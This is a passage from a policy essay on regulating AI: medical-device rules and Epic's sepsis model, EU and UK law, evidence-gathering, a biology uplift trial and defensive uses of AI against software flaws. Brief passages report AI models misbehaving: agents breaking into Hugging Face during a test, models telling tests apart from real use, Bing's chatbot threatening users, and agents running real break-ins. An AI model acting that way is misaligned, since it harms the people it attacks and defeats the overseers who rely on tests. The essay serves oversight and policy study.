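These numbers measure authorizations and are weak evidence that patients benefit. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* describes a study of 1,357 AI devices cleared by early December 2025. The researchers could link only 34 to registered prospective trials, and only three had a study of outcomes that matter to patients, such as death or readmission. A government that copied the American system would get a check on new devices but would still need to find out whether they help patients.

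Device review cannot establish whether a tool works in a particular hospital. In independent tests, the performance of Epic's original sepsis model ranged from worse than chance to good, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

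The new version of Epic's sepsis model lets each hospital adjust it to the hospital's own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems that had made this adjustment. They measured how well it ranked patients by risk, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also calculated the alarm setting, on the model's scale from 0 to 100, that would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

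| Health system | Ranking accuracy | Alarm setting that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one everywhere, but at these settings at least 74 of every 100 flagged patients did not have sepsis. Each site also has to choose its own setting. If Michigan had used Emory's setting of 37, it would have missed far more than 40% of its cases. The results also somewhat overstate performance, because the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up 10% to 30% of cases.

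Hospitals should have to validate the model because only they have the patient records and staffing plans needed to choose a setting for it. Epic knows which inputs it used and how it tested the model, so it should have to disclose both. Requiring validation would change what hospitals do, since many health systems skip it and more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

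**Liability.** If a patient dies after the alarm fails to sound, a court might consider the responsibility of Epic, which designed the model, the hospital, which chose the alarm setting, and the clinicians, who treated the patient. Narayanan and Kapoor see a role for liability but warn that causation is often uncertain and that the fear of lawsuits can discourage useful technology. Both problems arise here. A model set to catch 60% of cases will miss 40% even when it works as intended, so one missed case does not prove a defect. The family would also have to show that an earlier alarm would have changed the treatment. When the new version caught a case, its typical lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 hours in one health system to 7.1 hours in another. That could matter a great deal, since CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports that survival falls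 by up to 8% for each hour of delay.

Records of what Epic disclosed and whether the hospital tested the model would make such a case much easier to decide. The fault would lie mainly with Epic if it had hidden a known flaw, but more of it would lie with the hospital if Epic had disclosed the flaw and the hospital had never tested the model.

### Three drafting errors

Narayanan and Kapoor support regulation of this kind but warn that badly drafted rules can block useful AI. One error is to label a whole domain "high-risk". Insurers, employers and welfare offices use AI for some decisions that change people's lives, but also to turn scanned forms into text. Risk varies more between tasks within a domain than between domains. The FDA's distinction between a long-term heart forecast and a 24-hour one is a good model for avoiding this error.

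Lawmakers also err when they make the developer of a general-purpose model responsible for every use of it, because this imposes duties the developer cannot carry out. A company that trains a language model cannot know that a clinic will use it to summarize allergy records, and it cannot train the clinic's staff. It can describe what it tested and warn customers when the model changes. The company that builds a medical product on the model can test that product, and the clinic can check it on its own patients.

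The last error is to divide decisions into automated and not automated. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, for instance, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". In practice, the degree of oversight varies. A person might approve every decision, review a random sample or examine only the unusual cases. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if the law treats the last two as having no oversight at all, organizations have little reason to develop them. A company can also evade a binary rule by hiring someone to approve every decision without reviewing it.

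In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper suggesting a graded alternative for medical devices that use generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Scrutiny would increase with a device's clinical importance and autonomy, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is open for comment until 19 October, and by September the FDA had authorized no device that uses generative AI.

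### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU AI Act regulates both uses of AI and AI models. Its high-risk rules cover listed uses in fields such as hiring, credit and education, along with AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. These rules require companies to manage risks, keep documentation and provide for human oversight. The Act partly avoids the error of labeling whole domains as high-risk, since it lists particular uses and exempts some narrow procedural tasks. Narayanan and Kapoor nonetheless consider it a "credible" concern that Europe's rules for high-risk AI could produce a runaway bureaucracy.

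Other parts of the Act apply to developers of general-purpose models, whatever their customers do with them. All of these developers must document their models, with some relief for open models, and those with the most capable models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The Act presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Narayanan and Kapoor accept transparency rules for developers, so the documentation duties fit their program fairly well. The computing threshold fits less well, because it subjects a model to regulation based on the amount of computation used to train it, before anyone has put it to a particular use.

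Europe has delayed the half of the AI Act that is closer to the program of *AI as Normal Technology*. The duties on model developers began to apply in August 2025. The duties on high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The European Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Regulating by use has the drawback that each use needs detailed rules, which take time to prepare. A country that relies on existing sector rules can avoid some of this work.

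The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies almost entirely on existing regulators. Since 2023 the government has asked regulators, such as those for finance, medicines and data protection, to apply common principles like safety and fairness within their own fields. The UK government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks...*, called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

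| Regime | What triggers the duties | Who bears them | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US medical device law | The medical purpose of the software | Manufacturer | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | A listed use or regulated product | Developer of the system and the organization using it | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's generality, with more duties for the most capable | Model developer | Applying since August 2025 |
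| UK | Existing law in each sector | Whoever that law covers | In force, with no general AI law |

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer several regulators, ideally competing with one another, so that a mistake by one does not affect every use of AI. A single regulator, however, would give people one place to complain if they suspect that an algorithm has wrongly refused them a job or a benefit, and would let scarce technical staff work together. A new body would resolve part of this dispute if it handled complaints and lent experts to the sector regulators without taking over their powers. If it replaced them, it would have to rebuild their expertise in medicine, finance and employment law.

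### Competition and utility rules

Rules about how AI is used do little about the market power of companies that supply computing to everyone else. In his talk *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Asad Ramzanali (2025) of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator applies the "normal technology" idea to this problem. He divides the industry into chips, cloud computing, models and applications, and argues that policymakers neglect the cloud. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about two thirds of the cloud market, and they also design chips, build models and invest in other AI companies. Ramzanali says that cloud companies give the firms they have invested in priority over other startups, but he names no case.

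Ramzanali proposes tools that governments have long used on railroads and utilities. Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to combine services or switch providers. Under non-discrimination rules, a cloud company would have to offer rival AI developers the same terms as its own partners. Structural separation, the most drastic of the three, would stop a company from owning businesses in both layers. He compares the cloud companies to American railroads, which by his account held 90% of the coal market at the start of the 20th century. States and later Congress responded with rules against discriminatory pricing.

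The comparison supports non-discrimination rules better than it supports separation. A cloud company that favors its partners directly causes the harm, so banning favoritism would not be an extraordinary intervention by Kapoor and Narayanan's test. Separation would end investments that help pay for training new models, and the government would need stronger evidence that milder rules had failed to justify it. Interoperability also matters in hospitals. If Epic's record system works smoothly with other companies' sepsis tools, a hospital can compare the tools on its own patients and drop the worse ones.

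In *The New "Normal"*, a June 2026 review for Jotwell, the legal scholar Paul Ohm agrees that ordinary lawmaking can handle AI but thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely too much on resilience. He wants them to pay more attention to how AI strengthens companies that are already too powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power among the most important risks of normal AI, but they give little detail on how to reduce it. Ramzanali's tools would supply some of that detail.

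### Practical objections

Agencies differ greatly in how much they know about AI. Even the FDA, which has a dedicated digital health center, has issued guidance with large gaps. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the FDA announced the January revision as focused on AI but did not explain how AI products could meet the four conditions. The FDA also did not define "time-critical", the term that decides whether many tools count as devices. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to hire more technical experts. Moving AI oversight to one expert agency would not be enough, because finding the flaw in Epic's model required knowing when doctors prescribe antibiotics and when that information enters the record.

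Some uses also fall between regulators or at the edge of one regulator's authority. The FDA's January guidance concentrates on tools for health professionals and announces no new policy for health chatbots or symptom checkers. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study that found no AI device authorized under a psychiatric review panel through 2025, although people confide in chatbots about their mental health. AI laboratories are a larger gap, since no sector regulator covers them. A government could have one office list the uses that no agency oversees and assign each to a regulator. In the United States, state legislatures can also fill gaps, unless federal law preempts them.

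Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulators could act too late if adoption were very fast, but in 2025 they said they had seen no rapid adoption of AI in consequential tasks. Epic's model is a difficult case for their view because it spread widely before the FDA had authorized any tool of its kind. It shows that adoption can be too fast for a particular regulator even when it isn't fast across the whole economy.

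Agencies usually cannot see inside the models either, but they can often judge a product without seeing inside it. Epic's model is proprietary, but outside researchers exposed its weaknesses by comparing its alerts with patients' outcomes. This method works less well when a medical product depends on another company's language model, because that model may change after the product has passed its tests. The FDA's August paper raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model as well as the device. A health regulator would then need information from a company that may sell no medical products, and could get it through the transparency duties that Narayanan and Kapoor already accept for model developers.

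## Gathering evidence before and while regulating

"Evidence-based AI policy" can mean waiting for evidence of harm before regulating, or passing rules now that will produce the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) separates substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which limit how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. Not knowing whether an ingredient is harmful may be a reason to delay banning it, but it is also a reason to make manufacturers list it on the packet.

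In their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should treat reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right, which may take "evidence-seeking policies" as well as research funding. They also want governments to consider how any other AI policy affects the supply of evidence. This consideration can favor either side of a dispute. For example, open models help outside researchers study risks, but people's use of closed models is easier to monitor. Narayanan and Kapoor would adopt process rules now but require a high standard of proof before restricting development, so the criticism that their program causes delay applies differently to each part.

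### What each instrument would reveal

Mandatory transparency would show what developers tested, what they found and what they did about it. In February 2023 Microsoft announced a chatbot for its Bing search engine that sometimes threatened the people using it. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the decisions behind it. Companies also have a reason not to write dangers down, since lawyers warn them that an engineer's email about a design flaw can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues would require developers to document risks and to give regulators the full record and the public a redacted one.

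Adverse-event reporting would show how AI fails in ordinary use. The AI Incident Database already collects reports of failures, but it takes them from the news, so it over-represents the failures journalists find newsworthy. Mandatory reporting would be more complete, though regulators would also need to know how often people use each system to calculate its failure rate.

Employees know things that their company leaves out of its reports, and whistleblower protection lets them speak up without losing their jobs. Casper and colleagues would protect people who report violations of AI rules. That would not cover an employee who reports something dangerous but legal, so a government with few AI rules needs broader protection.

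Outside researchers who probe a company's model for flaws may face a lawsuit or lose their accounts. A legal safe harbor protects those who do this in good faith, and it would expose flaws that the developer missed or did not want to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor want legal protections for researchers, while Casper and colleagues ask only that developers disclose whether they offer their own safe harbor.

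Monitoring real use would show what people do with a model after its release. It would miss much of the use of open models, because anyone can run one on their own computer, where the developer can't observe it. Kapoor and colleagues suggest in their 2024 paper on open models that companies hosting such models for others could do some of the monitoring.

Narayanan and Kapoor also see a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI, because safety research concentrates on what models can do. Studies of real attacks would show which steps AI made easier, and therefore where defenses would help most.

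In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions for 15 measures of this kind. The European Union had adopted 14 of them at least in part. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada each had only one in force, a government AI institute.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Evidence is only useful to a regulator if it answers the right question. Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to tell researchers what kinds of evidence they can act on, and they give marginal risk as an example. The framework comes from the 2024 paper on open models, which Narayanan and Kapoor still list among their foundational essays. It adapts a method from computer security and has six steps:

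1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would proceed.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defenses that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given steps 2 and 3.
5. Ask how easily defenders could adapt to whatever is new.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to two kinds of misuse. They judged the added risk from open models low, as of early 2024, for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, so the framework can count against open models. Such images already existed, but someone with no photo-editing skill can make them using an open model that another person has adapted. Restricting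 access to these models is generally not feasible because many of them run on a phone or laptop.

A prominent claim about biological risk is that AI could enable people with no laboratory training to build a dangerous virus. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), which reports a randomized trial run by the nonprofit Active Site. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They gave 77 of them, chosen at random, access to leading AI models and the internet, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. Over eight weeks, each person worked without instruction on tasks that model the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The core steps were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't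 know which group a sample came from.

| Step | What the trial contributes |
|---|---|
| Threat | A novice works alone in an equipped laboratory |
| Existing risk | With the internet alone, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) completed the core sequence |
| Existing defenses | Nothing, since the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials |
| Added risk | With AI as well, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed it |
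| Ease of defense | Nothing |
| Uncertainty | Few people succeeded, the models date from mid-2025, and many participants used them poorly |

The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off. They are therefore a reasonable stand-in for equally capable open models, whose users can remove the safeguards. But the trial compared AI with no AI, so it can't show how much an open release would add to what people already get from closed models.

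The numbers are also too small to rule out a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues designed the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. The base rate was only 6.6%, and they calculate that this gave them about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (a success rate of about 12% with AI) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling (about 17%). The result is strong evidence against a jump to 40% but only weak evidence against a jump to 12%.

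The researchers did find signs of a smaller benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. More of the AI group also reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

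### Why the answer may not last

Tests on a computer give a very different impression. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities. On one test of virology troubleshooting, leading experts averaged 22% and the latest models 55% to 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A regulator who relied on such scores would have expected a large effect in the laboratory.

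One explanation for the gap is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn by doing. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. If a lack of tacit knowledge is the main barrier, better chatbots will not remove it quickly.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, offer a less reassuring explanation. They and colleagues at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the research organization RAND reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. By the original count, 56 people in the AI group had asked for the right materials for the DNA task but only 12 completed it, which suggested that most had failed at the hands-on work. But many of the 56 had also asked for wrong materials, and only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination of materials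 and a method that could have worked. The success rate at the hands-on stage might therefore have been as high as 41% (12 in 29) rather than 21% (12 in 56). Much of the failure came earlier, at a step where the models often gave wrong advice.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. This is a reason to expect newer models to help more, but it does not measure how much more, and some of the people who chose wrongly might have failed at the lab work anyway. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest path to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals should not count on inexperience to stop people.

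The marginal-risk framework has a weakness that matters more as models improve. If regulators compare each new model only with those already available, each release may add only a little risk while the total grows a great deal. They can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the 6.6% success rate of novices working without AI in 2025. Most current evaluations do not systematically compare models even with existing tools and closed models, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the framework covers only risks someone has already thought of, that it does not weigh risks against benefits, and that they left AI takeover out of their analysis. The framework is therefore of little use for the loss-of-control scenarios that most divide the two camps.

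### The charge of delay

In 2024 Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers, including Narayanan, published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that the risks behind any "highly committal" policy should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They set out four milestones: a list of the ways AI could cause harm, research on the marginal risk of each, a list of possible policies, and a plan for which policies to adopt under which conditions. A version appeared in *Science* in 2025.

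Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, who joined as co-authors for the *Science* version, led the group behind the 2025 California Report on Frontier AI Policy with Fei-Fei Li, who co-wrote both versions. Governor Newsom had asked for the report when he vetoed SB 1047. It recommended transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and adverse-event reporting. Because it accepted modeling and the history of other industries as evidence, it did not recommend that legislators wait for observed harm.

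Casper and colleagues accept that evidence is indispensable but think a high standard of proof draws attention to some risks over others. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and much of their funding comes from the companies that regulation would affect. Unprecedented disasters leave no record until they happen. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers neglected the warnings partly because of those successes. Casper and colleagues compare calls for more evidence on AI with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation. They object that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to AI companies, including Meta, and they call the milestones "unworkably vague".

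The tobacco comparison shows that people can ask for more evidence in bad faith, but not that Narayanan and Kapoor are doing so, and their proposals suggest they are not. They support mandatory disclosure, incident reports, whistleblower protection and legal protection for outside researchers, all of which a company trying to hide evidence would oppose. Casper and colleagues want much the same measures, and they concede that limited understanding can be a legitimate, though not necessarily decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules.

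Some disagreement about process rules remains. Casper and colleagues would require developers to register their most expensive models with the government, because a badly drawn threshold would only mean some extra paperwork for a few companies. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer rules about use. But a rule meant to gather evidence has to apply to whoever holds it, and only the developer can hold evidence about a model that nobody has deployed. A reporting duty would also rank low on Narayanan and Kapoor's scale of extraordinary interventions, since it doesn't stop anyone from building anything.

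The charge of delay is much stronger for restrictions, because good evidence takes longer to produce than new models do. A co-author of the biology trial, writing for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, says the trial took a team of four more than a year. Four leading models came out while it was running, and the results appeared six months after the last session. Companies usually plan to release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. If a government refused to restrict any model until a trial had shown harm, it would always judge the current model by evidence about an older one.

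METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and using quicker tests for each release in between. The first trial cost $1.9 million, less than one of the standard biology benchmarks cost, so skilled staff are scarcer than money. METR also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

### Early evidence and who controls it

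Governments get more warning of some risks than others. Cyberattacks are common and leave traces, so investigators can learn from small ones before a very large one happens. Biological attacks are too rare to learn from in this way. No AI-enabled bioattack has occurred, and Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* gives this as one reason experts still disagree about how worried to be. Researchers can still test the skills an attack would require, as Hong and colleagues did, although they chose one of the easier cases. Studying whether AI helps a team of experts design a new weapon would be harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established procedure to score them against.

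Loss-of-control incidents can also serve as early warnings, as when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. However, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* warns that leading models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and when they do, good behavior in a test is weak evidence of safety.

Companies hold much of this evidence. METR could investigate the July incident because OpenAI gave it more than a thousand transcripts. Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the agreed terms excluded the quality of OpenAI's own investigation from METR's review. METR stood by its conclusions but admitted that, while drafting its report, it had worried about whether developers would invite it back. An investigator with a legal right of access would not depend on an invitation.

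Companies also pay for some of the research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the biology trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorized publication, though funders had no authority over the design. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. None of this shows that the findings are biased, but publishing the methods and predictions before a study begins, as Hong and colleagues did with their main outcome, makes bias harder to introduce and easier to detect.

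### Deciding in advance what would be enough

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor nor Casper and colleagues specify what result would justify a restriction. A survey linked to the biology trial shows how a government might do so. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters and experts to predict the trial's results. They also asked how likely it was that people would, by accident or on purpose, cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage.

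The median forecaster expected 27% of the AI group to complete the core sequence, about five times the actual figure. The median estimate for the outbreak was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. Among the forecasters who answered again after learning the results, the median fell to 0.2% and the estimates moved closer together. They had also seen one another's forecasts, so the trial results may not explain the whole change. Still, this is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the camps' differences are unlikely to be resolved by evidence.

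Parry and colleagues then asked what results from a future trial would change the forecasters' minds. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median estimate for the outbreak would rise to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Narayanan and Kapoor would distrust these probabilities, for the reasons they give about extinction forecasts. But a government can set a threshold for the trial result itself, without estimating the probability of an outbreak. METR gives a gap of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would clarify what policymakers should do. A legislature could decide now that a gap of this size would trigger specific measures, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders. That would make it harder to respond to a worrying result by asking for another study.

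Periodic trials work best for closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result. METR says its plan for such trials doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, which include open weights. If open models are only months behind closed ones, as Kapoor and Narayanan estimate, and the results of the next closed-model trial take six months, open models of similar ability may already be public by then.

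## Building resilience against misuse

People may learn that a model is dangerous only after it is available to download. Narayanan and Kapoor's main answer to misuse is therefore to prepare the likely targets, whatever happens to the models. They call this resilience in their 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, taking the idea from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens, who define it as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm". A resilient system may change a great deal after a shock, as long as it keeps its core functions and values.

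### Resilience among the alternatives

Marchant and Stevens list resilience as one of four ways to govern a new technology. Before any harm occurs, risk analysis tries to estimate the danger, and precaution restricts the technology in case the danger is real. After harm occurs, liability makes someone pay for it, and resilience limits the damage. Marchant and Stevens think risk analysis and precaution suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify before people use it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree.

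Resilience also requires work in advance. A hospital has to copy its records before an attack to be able to restore them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the idea by separating shocks from harms. A shock might be a sudden improvement in what attackers can do, the release of a powerful open model, or the theft of a closed one, none of which hurts anybody by itself. They want resilience both to make a shock less likely to cause harm and to limit the harm if it does.

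They sort the measures into four groups:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labor markets.
2. Building the capacity to respond, through research funding, transparency from developers of high-stakes systems, technical experts in government, international cooperation and public understanding of AI.
3. Setting up direct defenses, including early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for researchers and whistleblowers, and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
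4. Spreading AI and the authority over it, through competition, open models, wide access to AI for defense, and several regulators in place of one.

The first three groups are the "no regret" measures. The fourth is the exception, because it could make a superintelligence harder to contain.

The line between direct defenses and spreading AI is blurred, because they differ mainly in how many people get access. Paying a software company to use AI for defense counts as a direct defense, while making AI widely available to defenders counts as spreading it. A government could start with trusted defenders and widen access later, roughly as Anthropic has done with its most capable models for finding security flaws.

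### Phishing, stage by stage

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe more exactly where defenses can go. In their model, someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Rules about models affect the first two stages, while what they call adaptation affects the rest. Adaptation can make the harmful use harder or costlier, make it less likely to succeed, or limit the consequences.

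A phishing attack, for example, has several stages, and each needs a different defense. The table combines suggestions from Bernardi and colleagues with those of Narayanan and Kapoor.

| What the attacker does | What prevents or limits it | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Collects names and details of staff | Making contact details harder to find | Employer |
| Sends a persuasive message | Filters that detect suspicious patterns | Email provider |
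| Gets someone to open a malicious page | Browser warnings and staff training | Browser maker and employer |
| Enters the system with a stolen password | Limits on who can open sensitive files, with approval from a colleague | Employer and software supplier |
| Sells or uses the stolen documents | False documents planted among the real ones | Employer |

AI can research the victim and write the message, but most of these defenses work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the text. They still need strengthening because AI lets an attacker send more messages and tailor each one.

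The right-hand column matters most for small organizations. A filter run by a large email provider protects a village school that has no security staff, but training and access limits work only if someone at the school organizes them. Narayanan and Kapoor say that resilience usually means control at the lowest possible level. For the least capable organizations, it often depends on control at a higher level, because a few large suppliers provide most of their protection.

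### When finding flaws becomes easy

Computer security has already adapted to tools that are far better than people at finding flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. Symbolic execution treats the inputs as unknowns and calculates which values would make the program run each part of its code. In their 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan point out that defenders funded most of this work. Companies also paid outsiders to report flaws, improved browsers and operating systems, and got better at issuing patches, and nobody had to restrict access to computers.

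Older tools, however, mostly left an expert to work out how to turn a flaw into an attack, and new AI models can do some of that too. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic completed in 2026, found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and built an attack that would let someone convincingly fake a bank's website. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found it to be the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep cyberattacks. These simulations don't measure how often real attacks would succeed.

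Anthropic did not release the model to the public because it thought no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. In April 2026 it began Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders access first in the hope that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. The early partners included Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft.

Within weeks, about 50 of the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older model. By October the partners had reported at least 129,000 verified flaws from April to July, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. That figure comes from a survey of some partners, and Anthropic believes the true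 number is at least five times higher.

Outsiders cannot check most of this. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to give details. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But this secrecy also means that the best evidence for giving defenders early access comes from the company that runs the program.

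**Patching open-source software.** Open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, shows more clearly what happens after a flaw is found. By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 of them were serious. Anthropic had by then reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

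Companies using one of Anthropic's publicly available models patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were fixing their own code with their own staff, while many open-source maintainers are volunteers. The gap suggests that shortages of money and staff limit security at least as much as lack of access to AI does.

The backlog has since grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) analyzes Anthropic's public ledger of flaws in open-source software. On 2 November the ledger listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes. Over the previous two months Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

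Those numbers exaggerate the failure. Most of the findings are unconfirmed, and the ledger leaves out what Glasswing partners fix in their own products. It probably also misses some other fixes, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 officially catalogued flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number the ledger marks as fixed. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells information about security flaws.

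Other details in the analysis are harder to dismiss. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, judged that 19 of 34 published reports described no vulnerability. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess the rest. Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 in two months, which suggests other people had found many of the same flaws. If other defenders can find them, attackers with good tools probably can too.

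VulnCheck thinks Anthropic overstated the danger, because attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws. But low rates of exploitation are normal. Of roughly 95,000 flaws catalogued in 2026, only about 200 are on the US government's list of those that attackers have used, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). Flaws that defenders fix in time also shouldn't appear in such a count. The low number could therefore mean either that Anthropic exaggerated the danger or that the defense succeeded.

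A patch protects only the people who install it. Microsoft shipped more than 5,100 security fixes in the first eleven months of 2026, including nearly 1,100 in November. In 2025 it averaged about 100 a month. Somebody in every hospital and town hall has to install these updates and deal with any that break something.

Delaying updates is also becoming more dangerous, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) describes a November report in which Google and its security firm Mandiant found AI agents carrying out whole stages of real break-ins. In at least one operation, AI turned newly released patches into working attacks without human help. Releasing patches faster therefore protects organizations that install them quickly but can increase the danger to those that do not.

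In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that progress in finding flaws automatically tended to favor defenders. In September 2026 they wrote that AI agents could plausibly change that. They were not certain, but they thought the evidence was strong enough to warrant urgent action. They also admitted that they had underestimated how fast AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They still think that most criminals have more trouble making money from a break-in than carrying one out. This difficulty would slow fraud and extortion but would not deter someone whose aim is sabotage.

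The Google findings came two months later and support the call for urgency. They don't show that attackers now have the advantage overall, because they describe new methods without measuring the damage they have caused.

Defenders can also limit how much of their code outsiders can reach, so that they depend less on finding each flaw. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic searched 25 open-source projects for code that outsiders could reach but didn't need to. OpenSSH, a program for logging in to computers remotely, let strangers reach 4,500 lines of experimental code that was supposed to be switched off. Its developers then blocked people who had not logged in from reaching about 20% of the code. A change like this protects against every undiscovered flaw in the affected code. It also helps small organizations more than a long list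 of bugs would, because the supplier makes the change once for all its users.

### Biological weapons after the information stage

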